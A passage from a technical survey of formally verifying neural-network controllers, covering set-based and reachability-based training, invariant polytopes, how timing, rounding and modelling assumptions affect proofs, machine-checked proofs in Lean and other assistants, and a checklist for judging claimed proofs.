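This comparison covers only one pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues do not report the weights or the number of undecided neurons, so the results show a large effect but not its cause. They also do not compare the two controllers' routes or control effort, so the controllers can be called equally good only in that both meet the specification.

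### Set-based training

Adversarial training, a common way to make networks more robust, adds perturbed inputs that an attack has found. The resulting networks resist such attacks but remain hard to verify, according to Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Their own method, which they developed for classifiers, passes a whole set through the network at every training step:

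1. Take a box of radius ε around a training input.
2. Enclose the network's outputs over this box in a zonotope.
3. Compute a loss from the zonotope's position, which measures accuracy, and its size, which measures robustness.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

Koller and colleagues want to train networks that a fast algorithm can verify without splitting. They compute a gradient for every point of the output zonotope. A penalty on the zonotope's size pulls each point toward the centre, so training shrinks the set directly. Earlier methods also computed output sets during training, but used them only to find the worst output and derived a single gradient from it.

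Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to controllers. They train two networks, an actor that serves as the controller and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor receives a box of states around the observed one and returns a zonotope of commands, and the simulated plant executes the command at its centre. If the critic's output has centre c and diameter D, and the target is y, the critic's loss is

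½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln D

where η sets the weight of the size penalty. The actor's update raises the estimated reward at the centre and shrinks both the command set and the critic's output set. Wendl and colleagues report proofs for input perturbations up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning, using several verification tools.

A penalty on the command set can conflict with the task. For a controller u = −kx and a box of radius ε, the command set has diameter 2kε, so the penalty favors a smaller k. But the scalar loop x′ = x + u is stable only if k is greater than 1. The reward has to keep k above 1, and it may fail to if η is too large.

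*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) extends set-based training from neural controllers and classifiers to neural certificates.

### Reachable sets in the training loss

Training can also penalise the reachable sets of the whole loop, because CROWN computes its bounds from the weights through operations that automatic differentiation can handle. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would move each bound.

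Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train controllers for discrete-time loops in this way, without a reward signal or an existing controller to imitate. In each iteration, they compute one box per time step from the initial set to the horizon, evaluate a loss on these boxes and adjust the weights. The loss is a weighted sum of several terms:

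- **Reach:** the distance from each box's centre to the centre of the goal.
- **Overlap:** the volume that each box shares with a region. Training should increase it for the goal and reduce it for obstacles.
- **Tightness:** the volume of each box.
- **Invariance:** the change in the box's upper and lower limits from one step to the next, counted only from a chosen step onward.

The reach term guides the early part of training, when the boxes do not yet touch the goal and the overlap is zero whichever way they move. (The printed weights for the first unicycle experiment would reward overlap with obstacles. This is probably a misprint, since the signs differ between experiments.)

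The unicycle in these experiments is simpler than the competition's. It has three state variables, and the network sets the speed directly. The car starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each variable, and has to reach a region around (7, 7) without touching two obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues compare three controllers:

| Controller | Source of gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | numerical estimates, as in an earlier method | motion is sensitive to the starting state, and the task fails |
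| Affine function | CROWN | sampled runs avoid the obstacles and reach the goal, but the bounds hit an obstacle |
| Network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons | CROWN | reaches the goal in 24 steps, and the bounds avoid both obstacles |

The comparison with numerical gradients is inexact because that method used a slightly different loss. Both methods worked on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system. Training took 45 s with CROWN's gradients and 188 s with numerical ones.

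In a second experiment, which isolates the tightness term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained one controller with a weight of 4 on volume and another with a weight of 0.05. The two controllers' sampled trajectories are almost identical, but CROWN's boxes are much tighter for the first. This is more direct evidence than the navigation pair gave that training can make a controller's specification easier to prove without changing how it drives, though it comes from plots of a single example.

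For invariance, they trained on a 40-step horizon and applied the invariance term from step 22. A small value of this term does not prove invariance, because a box that moves only slightly can still extend outside its previous position. They therefore checked containment and found that the box at step 23 lies inside the box at step 22, which makes the step-22 box forward invariant. That box spans 8.4 to 13.9 in x and −0.55 to 0.46 in y, and touches neither obstacle. The goal spans only 11.5 to 12.5 in x, so the result proves that the car stays safe forever but not that it stays in the goal.

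The quadrotor model has six state variables, three positions and three velocities, and the network commands accelerations. It includes drag and some coupling between directions but leaves out roll, pitch and yaw, which make the twelve-variable benchmark difficult. The initial set is large, 1 unit wide in every variable. The drone has to fly from there to (3, 3, 3) past two spherical obstacles in 20 steps of 0.4 s. Two extra loss terms penalise boxes that enter an obstacle or come within 1 unit of it, so the penalty starts before a collision. After 3,000 iterations, none of the boxes touches an obstacle. Chaudhury and colleagues also report that the drone reaches the goal in 20 steps, but they do not say that the last box lies inside the goal, which is needed to prove the reach half.

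### Training for an invariant polytope

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) choose a set first and then train the controller to make it invariant. They build on the embedding system, which needs one evaluation to prove that a box is invariant, and extend it to polytopes with more pairs of faces than there are state variables.

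The position-velocity loop with u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, which has no invariant box around zero, shows why extra faces help. Take a box and add a limit on the sum:

- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- −1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1

On the face x₁ = 1, the third condition forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the position cannot increase. On the face x₂ = 1, it forces x₁ ≤ 0, and x₂′ = −2x₁ − 3 is at most −1. On the face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum decreases at a rate of 2. The opposite faces follow by symmetry, so this hexagon is invariant.

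To automate the argument, Harapanahalli and Coogan treat x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ as the state of a larger system. An ordinary embedding system would ignore the relation between these three quantities, so their method uses the relation to shrink each face before bounding the motion there. The three quantities can be converted back into the original two in many ways, which all agree on real states but give different bounds. Training searches for a good conversion along with the network's weights.

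For each face, let v be the bound on the outward speed. The training loss adds up

ReLU(v + ε)

over all faces, where ε is a small positive margin. The loss is zero exactly when every bound points inward by at least ε, which proves invariance. Training can therefore check for a proof at every iteration with almost no extra computation. In the scalar loop with u = −kx and the interval [−1, 1], exact bounds give v = 1 − k at both ends. The loss pushes k up until it reaches 1 + ε and then has no further effect. A penalty on the size of the command set would push k in the opposite direction.

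They first test the method on a segway with three state variables, whose physical parameters may each be off by 2%. The network imitates a linear controller while the loss enforces invariance. The comparison is with FI-ODE, an earlier method that trains first and then checks samples along the boundary of a Lyapunov function's sublevel set:

| Method | Total time | Volume of the invariant set |
|---|---|---|
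| Polytope training | 150 s, of which 139 s is compilation | 0.00152 |
| FI-ODE | 2,758 s | 0.158 |

Polytope training is 18 times as fast as FI-ODE, but its invariant set is about a hundred times smaller. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because they fix the polytope's shape in advance, whereas FI-ODE can adapt its set during training.

The second test uses a platoon of vehicles that share one network. With 4 vehicles and 8 state variables, training took 7 seconds after 36 seconds of setup. With 28 vehicles and 56 state variables, it took about 17 minutes after 8 minutes of setup. The loss contained only the invariance term, so the test shows that the method scales but not how well the vehicles would drive if they also had a task.

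### Backward sets as a guide for training

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, start from a planned trajectory that reaches the target safely without disturbances. Working backward from the target, they build a zonotope around each point of the plan. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed command leads into the next under every disturbance. To guarantee this for a nonlinear plant, they linearise the plant along the plan and treat the linearisation error as an additional disturbance.

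They then train a network to steer states from each zonotope toward the centre of the next. The network's architecture keeps its commands within the allowed limits and ensures that it outputs the planned command when the state is exactly on the plan. The zonotopes provide suitable training targets, which are otherwise hard to obtain for a task with obstacles and input limits.

The zonotopes guarantee only that suitable commands exist, and the trained network may output others. Xu and colleagues check the network with conformal prediction, which uses test runs to bound the error of a new run with a chosen probability. The zonotopes could support a sound proof as well. If a verifier showed that the network takes every state in each zonotope into the next, and the initial set lay in the first zonotope, the reach-avoid property would follow by induction. Each check would cover one step, so errors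 would not accumulate over the horizon.

### Choosing the verifier, the weights and the horizon

The verifier used in training affects what the network learns. For the scalar loop with u = −kx, computed by two neurons, and an Euler step of 0.1 from [−1, 1], bounding the state and the command by separate intervals puts the next state within 1.1 + 0.1k of zero. This bound is smallest at k = 0, so training on it alone would turn off the feedback and let the loop diverge. Linear bounds with α = 1/2 give 1.1 − 0.05k for k up to 11, which favours stronger feedback. A verifier that does not track how the command depends on the state is therefore a poor choice for training, even if it is fast.

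Speed still matters because training calls the verifier thousands of times. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* compares CROWN applied jointly across ten steps with a method that propagates sets one step at a time. The stepwise method was about 100 times as fast, and its sets were only slightly larger. It is reasonable to train with a fast stepwise method and save joint bounds and splitting for the final proof. The bounds must also stay finite, because an infinite set gives training no useful gradient. In the same paper's quadrotor tests, immrax returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases.

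The training loop should also have the same form as the loop in the specification. Polytope training assumes continuous feedback, for example, so its certificate does not cover a sample-and-hold controller.

How heavily to weight the proof penalty against the task loss depends on the penalty. Harapanahalli and Coogan find that large weights work well because their penalty falls to zero once the proof succeeds. A volume penalty never reaches zero, so a large weight keeps reducing performance to tighten bounds that are already good enough. In that case, it makes sense to start with a low weight and raise it only until the final check passes with some margin.

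Volume can also be misleading, because a box 5 units long and 0.01 wide has a volume of only 0.05 but does not fit inside a goal 1 unit long. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* instead sums the widths over all variables and steps and adds log(1 + sum) to the task loss. The logarithm prevents very large sets from dominating the loss. If a set grows by 30% per step, it is about 2,600 times as wide after 30 steps, but the logarithm of that factor is only 7.9.

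This growth is also the reason to begin with a short horizon. The paper's schedule starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon while shrinking the initial sets to their intended radius. A practical rule is to lengthen the horizon once the bounds are finite and the task error has stopped falling quickly.

The final training horizon should be close to the one in the specification, since bounds that are tight over a short run may loosen over a longer one. On quadrotor runs five times as long as those in its main tests, the paper's continuous-time analysis returned infinite sets in 42% of cases. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw ranges reduced this to 24%. If the required horizon is too long for training, an invariant set near the goal can shorten the part of the run that needs reachable sets.

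### Costs, and the final check

The first drawback is worse performance. In tests over 1,000 random initial sets in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability*, networks trained with the reachable-set penalty did slightly worse at prediction and tracking than ordinary ones. A small average loss may still matter for a task that needs the controller's full authority, such as recovering from a large disturbance.

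Training also takes more computation. Chaudhury and colleagues' unicycle run had 20,000 iterations of 24 steps each, or 480,000 bounding problems for one small network. The extra computation is most worthwhile when the final proof would otherwise need a lot of splitting, or when engineers have to repeat the proof often. Chaudhury and colleagues have the second case in mind, because their specifications change during operation.

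The network may also adapt to the looseness of one verifier's bounds. Part of the penalty then comes from approximation error in the bounds, and reducing it can make the network lose useful behaviour. Koller and colleagues criticise training with interval bounds for this reason, since large approximation errors can lead to poor performance. The navigation results suggest that set-based training does not have to be specific to one verifier, because the controller also became easier to verify with tools that use different bounds.

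None of these drawbacks makes a final proof less reliable, because a sound verifier checks the finished network without relying on how it was trained. The training loss is only a penalty, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a controller trained this way may still violate its specification. If the controller was fitted to a quirk of one set of bounds, the proof may fail or the controller may perform worse, but the verifier won't produce a false proof. Because the verifier checks only the specification, a controller that has become slow or wasteful can still pass, so engineers need to measure its performance separately.

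## What a proof covers, and how the proof itself is checked

A tool that reports a property as verified has proved a theorem about a model of the closed loop. The theorem applies to a machine only if the machine behaves as the model assumes. The proof could also be wrong if the program that produced it contains errors.

### The assumptions behind a verdict

| Assumption | Example from the competition | Not covered |
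|---|---|---|
| Plant equations | the single pendulum has no friction | a pendulum with a stiff joint |
| Disturbance bounds | the quadrotor has no disturbance | any gust of wind |
| Initial set | the unicycle's heading starts between 2.1 and 2.11 radians | a start one degree outside that range |
| Timing | each command takes effect at the moment of the reading | the time the network needs to compute |
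| State measurement | the controller reads the exact state | sensor error, unless the analysis adds it as a disturbance |
| Arithmetic | the network computes with real numbers | rounding on the onboard computer |

Some assumptions are easy to miss because they appear as plain numbers. In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead receives a constant braking command of −2, so the proof does not cover a car that brakes harder. For CartPole, the formula that Sasaki and colleagues print for the pole's moment of inertia gives 0.0101, but they list 0.0105. A proof for one value does not cover the other, and this benchmark allows a final error of only 0.001. Engineers can give such a parameter a range, as Harapanahalli and Coogan did for their segway, but this makes the reachable sets larger.

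### One loop under three timings

Timing assumptions can reverse a verdict. Take the scalar loop x′ = x + u with u = −2x and a control period of 1.2 s:

| Model | State after 1.2 s, starting from x | Is [−1, 1] invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous feedback | 0.30x | yes |
| One Euler step of 1.2 s | −0.2x | yes |
| Sample-and-hold | (2 − e^1.2)x ≈ −1.32x | no |

Under sample-and-hold, a trajectory from x = 1 gets the command −2 and follows x(t) = 2 − eᵗ until the next reading. It reaches zero after 0.69 s, but the command stays at −2, so the state passes −1 after 1.10 s and is at −1.32 when the controller reads it again. The next two readings are 1.74 and −2.30, and the second is in the region |x| ≥ 2 that earlier examples treated as unsafe.

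Under sample-and-hold, the interval is invariant only for periods up to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 s, but in the Euler model it stays invariant for steps up to 2 s. Over a 1.2 s period starting at x, a single Euler step keeps the initial rate of change, −x, and moves the state by only 1.2x, while the real motion speeds up and covers 2.32x. Dividing the period into twelve Euler steps of 0.1 s, with the command held throughout, puts the final state at −1.14x, which is enough to reveal the divergence.

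Even the sample-and-hold model leaves out delay. With a period of 0.5 s, the loop is stable if each command acts immediately. If every command takes effect one period late, the loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = 1.65xₖ − 1.30xₖ₋₁

and the state oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 14% per period. A controller that passes the sample-and-hold test can therefore fail on a slow computer.

### Published verdicts that change with timing

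Verification tools reach different verdicts on the single-pendulum benchmark under different control timings. The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 and must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove this for a control period of 0.05 s. Under continuous feedback, immrax refutes it with a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set, in which the angle is still above 1 at 0.5 s.

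Continuous feedback is therefore not always the easier case. In the scalar loop, sample-and-hold with a period of 0.5 s shrinks the state faster than continuous feedback because the controller keeps applying the strong command computed for the starting state. Something similar may happen in the pendulum, but Sasaki and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Akinwande and colleagues also mark the pendulum's specification as false in their Euler version, based on sampled trajectories. A plausible cause is that an Euler step updates the angle with the old velocity, so a torque affects the angle one step late. Under constant acceleration, ten Euler steps produce only 90% of the displacement that the acceleration should cause. None of this contradicts the three sample-and-hold proofs, which concern a different loop.

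In the TORA benchmark, a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring. Two of its three instances, "reach-sigmoid" and "reach-tanh", have the same task. The cart starts with position x₁ near −0.76 and velocity x₂ near −0.44, and within 5 s it must reach a state where x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ is between −0.9 and −0.6. All four competition tools prove both instances for the differential equation. Three of them model the controller as sample-and-hold, and immrax models it as continuous feedback. Akinwande and colleagues replace the differential equation with Euler steps of 0.5 s and mark both instances as false, again based on samples.

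The plant equations confirm their finding and show that the networks are not to blame. One Euler step is

- x₁ → x₁ + 0.5x₂
- x₂ → x₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.05 sin x₃

where x₃ is the arm's angle. Without the sine term, each step multiplies the distance of (x₁, x₂) from the origin by √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The arm can change this distance by at most 0.05 per step. After one step x₁ is still below −0.96, so the cart is not in the goal. From the second step onward the distance is at least 0.97 and keeps growing, but the farthest point of the goal is only 0.92 from the origin. No controller can therefore meet the specification in the Euler version. In the original equations, the spring by itself keeps the distance constant, and the arm can change it by up to 0.1 per second, which leaves the goal within reach.

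The same calculation casts doubt on the third instance, "remain", in which all four state variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 s. Akinwande and colleagues state an Euler step of 1 s. Three such steps give

x₁(3) = −2x₁(0) + 2x₂(0) + s, with |s| ≤ 0.3

where s collects the arm's contributions. With x₁(0) between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂(0) between −0.7 and −0.6, x₁ is between −3.1 and −2.1 after three steps, outside the permitted range for every controller. Yet their results list this instance as certified by five tools, including CLIPPER and CORA. The printed step, the printed equations or the verdicts must be wrong. One possibility is that the tools used a shorter step than the paper states. Until this is resolved, the discrete-time times for this instance are not evidence that its specification holds.

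### Rounding, bugs and settings

A proof can also fail to cover the running controller because of rounding. Suppose a controller computes −2x, adds 100,000,000 in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In exact arithmetic, the output is −2x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so for |x| ≤ 1 the sum rounds to exactly 100,000,000 and the output is 0. The theorem about the exact network is true, but the running controller provides no feedback. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard (2020) that exploited numerical error to refute claims of robustness.

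Rounding errors are usually far smaller. When the unicycle's command is close to zero, the network's raw output is close to 20, where adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 0.000002 apart. The benchmark's disturbance of up to 0.0001 could cover an error of that size in the acceleration. The benchmark includes no disturbance in the turning rate, so a proof would have to add one.

The verifier also rounds, and if it rounds an upper limit down, the computed set may no longer contain every true state. Interval arithmetic avoids this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up after every operation. A tool that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic can still give a trustworthy result if someone bounds the accumulated rounding error and the margin is much larger than that bound.

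Mistakes also occur when people or programs translate the problem. To run immrax, Akinwande and colleagues wrote a converter for the network files and checked that its outputs matched those of their own loader to within 0.0001. That tolerance is as large as the unicycle's disturbance bound. The competition's written descriptions also contain errors. The VerticalCAS description lists climb advisories of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably should be per minute. Its printed update rule increases the time until the aircraft meet, although the text describes that time as decreasing by one each second. A team that copied either error into its code would verify a different plant from the one intended.

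In a sound tool, hand-tuning the polynomial degree or the number of pieces can affect whether a proof succeeds, but it cannot make a false property pass. Settings that weaken the property itself, such as a smaller initial set or a numerical tolerance in the inequality, belong in the statement of the result. Tuning also makes bugs more dangerous, because an engineer who keeps trying settings until a proof succeeds is more likely to hit the rare ones where a bug produces a false proof.

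### What repeatability packages settle

The competition's organisers publish the teams' code and results, so anyone can check that a program returns the reported verdict and see which settings it used. Rerunning immrax on attitude control should show which of the two conflicting verdicts it returns.

Rerunning a tool does not show that its verdict is true, because a bug or a wrong equation produces the same output every time. Agreement between tools is better evidence, especially when they share little. CROWN-Reach and immrax both bound networks with CROWN, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between CROWN-Reach and CORA. Even independent tools can share a mistake in the problem description, as may have happened with the TORA "remain" instance.

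Akinwande and colleagues record the exact version of each tool. When they audited their settings, they found that they had been running CORA with one default configuration for all benchmarks. Correcting this reduced the reported volumes but didn't change CORA's verdicts. They promise to release CLIPPER's source code with a file that specifies its exact software environment.

### Proofs that a small program can check

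A proof assistant reduces the amount of software that users have to trust. The proof assistant Lean turns every proof into a formal object, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. Other software may search for the proof, but if an error there makes the proof invalid, the kernel rejects it.

The same division of work suits network bounds. For a ReLU neuron with inputs in [−1, 1], a GPU may search for a good slope α using inexact arithmetic. The checker only has to confirm that α lies between 0 and 1 and redo the final calculation with rigorous arithmetic. Any α in that range gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

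George and colleagues apply this approach to whole networks. They note that the network a verifier analyses can differ from the one that runs. For example, some export programs record only the operations executed in a single run and miss the other branches. TorchLean, their framework in Lean, represents a network as one graph whose meaning Lean defines precisely. Users can evaluate the graph with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, and TorchLean checks bounds from external tools against the same graph. George and colleagues do not verify the GPU code that TorchLean can use to run networks faster, and they label it an external interface.

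A proof also needs a theorem that connects a correct network bound to the behaviour of the closed loop. Doll and Shames (2026) formalise general theorems of this kind in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. Their Lyapunov theorem covers both single equilibria and whole sets, for systems that evolve in continuous time, in discrete time or with jumps. One proof covers all these cases because it doesn't require continuous motion and uses only the fact that the Lyapunov function V never increases along a trajectory, so every sublevel set of V maps into itself.

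They also prove the small-gain theorem for two subsystems in a feedback loop. If the subsystems amplify signals by factors of at most γ₁ and γ₂, and γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop amplifies outside signals by a bounded factor. For example, if γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.8 and a disturbance enters at one subsystem's input, the signal there is at most 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times as large as the disturbance, apart from a constant offset. An engineer could use the theorem to allow for actuator behaviour that the plant equations leave out.

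Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems but not whether the definitions mean what their authors intended. Suppose someone defines a set as invariant if every solution that starts in it and exists for all time stays in it. For x′ = x², the interval [0, 1] satisfies this definition, because every solution from a positive state grows to infinity in finite time and the definition ignores such solutions. But the solution from 0.5 is x(t) = 1/(2 − t), which leaves the interval after 1 s. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that [0, 1] is invariant under this faulty definition.

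Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, lacks the theorems that guarantee that solutions of differential equations exist for all time. According to Doll and Shames, nobody can yet complete a Lean proof that a fixed point of a differential equation is stable without assuming an unproved step.

### Joining a network verifier to a proof assistant

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into two parts. A network verifier proves a property ψ of the network, and a proof assistant proves that the system is safe with any controller that satisfies ψ. Their language, Vehicle, lets users write ψ once and translates it for both programs. An earlier project by Teuber and colleagues also obtained guarantees for all time but combined the two parts by hand.

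Their example is a car in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per step. Let pₖ be the car's sideways position and sₖ the sensor's reading of it, with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the last two readings and changes the sideways velocity by c, so that

pₖ₊₁ = 2pₖ − pₖ₋₁ + c + (change in wind)

Under the property ψ, c differs from −2sₖ + sₖ₋₁ by less than 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of zero. Substituting this into the equation cancels both earlier positions and leaves the wind's change (at most 1), the controller's deviation (less than 1.25) and the sensor errors (at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75). The next position is therefore less than 3 from the centre, and the next reading is less than 3.25 from zero. The same argument then applies at every later step.

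The verifier only has to analyse the network once, over a region with two inputs, and no reachable set grows over time. The hard part is finding a suitable ψ, which here was supplied by a person who understood the plant. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. For simplicity, they used a model that moves in discrete steps. In Rocq, they also used a model based on differential equations to prove that a medical device with a neural controller is safe for all time. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose proof assistant.

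A language model can also propose the certificate, as in LLM2Cert, where a solver or Lean checks it. The model does not have to be reliable, because a wrong certificate should fail the check. A person still has to read the formal statement, especially if the model wrote that too.

| Route | What still needs trust, besides the plant model |
|---|---|
| A reachability tool alone | the whole tool, its arithmetic and the team's translation of the problem |
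| TorchLean | Lean's kernel, the definitions, the match between the graph and the deployed network, and any GPU code |
| Doll and Shames's library | Lean's kernel, the definitions and any admitted steps |
| Vehicle | the proof assistant, the translation and the network verifier's result, unless something rechecks it |
| LLM2Cert | the solver or Lean's kernel, and the formal statement |

### From the model to a real machine

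The competition results and the comparison in *Closing the Loop* include no test on a physical vehicle, and Daggitt and colleagues' medical device is a mathematical model. In racing-car simulations by Clement and colleagues, a controller covered by a proof hit obstacles once steering delay and disturbances were present, and a physical test could reveal similar failures.

A useful hardware test would check the model's assumptions as well as whether the machine reaches its goal. At each reading, engineers can use the plant equations to predict the next state, then compare it with the measured one. The difference must stay within what the disturbance bounds and the known measurement error allow. In the unicycle benchmark, a disturbance of 0.0001 can change the speed by at most 0.00002 over one control period. If a real car's speed differed from the prediction by 0.001, the difference would be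 50 times that limit. The car might still park correctly, but the proof would not guarantee it.

### A checklist for judging a claimed proof

- **Property:** Are the initial set, goal, unsafe set and horizon in the proof the same as in the claim? Look for footnotes, such as the asterisk beside CORA's CartPole result, which is for a smaller initial set.
- **Timing:** Does the model hold commands for the real control period and include computing delay? If it uses Euler steps, does the proof bound the error and cover the motion between steps?
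- **Plant:** Which parameters have exact values, and how accurately has anyone measured them?
- **Disturbances:** Which equations contain them, and can they change during a run? Do recorded data stay within the bounds?
- **Measurement:** Does the controller receive the exact state or an estimate with bounded error?
- **Network:** Is the verified file the one that runs, with the same scaling of inputs and outputs and the same numerical precision?
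- **Rounding:** Does the tool round outward? If not, how does the margin compare with the possible rounding error?
- **Settings:** Do any tolerances or exclusions weaken the property?
- **Independent checks:** Can others rerun the proof? Has a different method confirmed it, with a model that someone else wrote from the original equations?
- **Formal proof:** If a proof assistant was involved, do the definitions match the intended property, and which steps or external results does the proof accept without checking?
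- **Hardware:** Has anyone compared the machine's measured motion with the model's predictions under the conditions in which it will operate?
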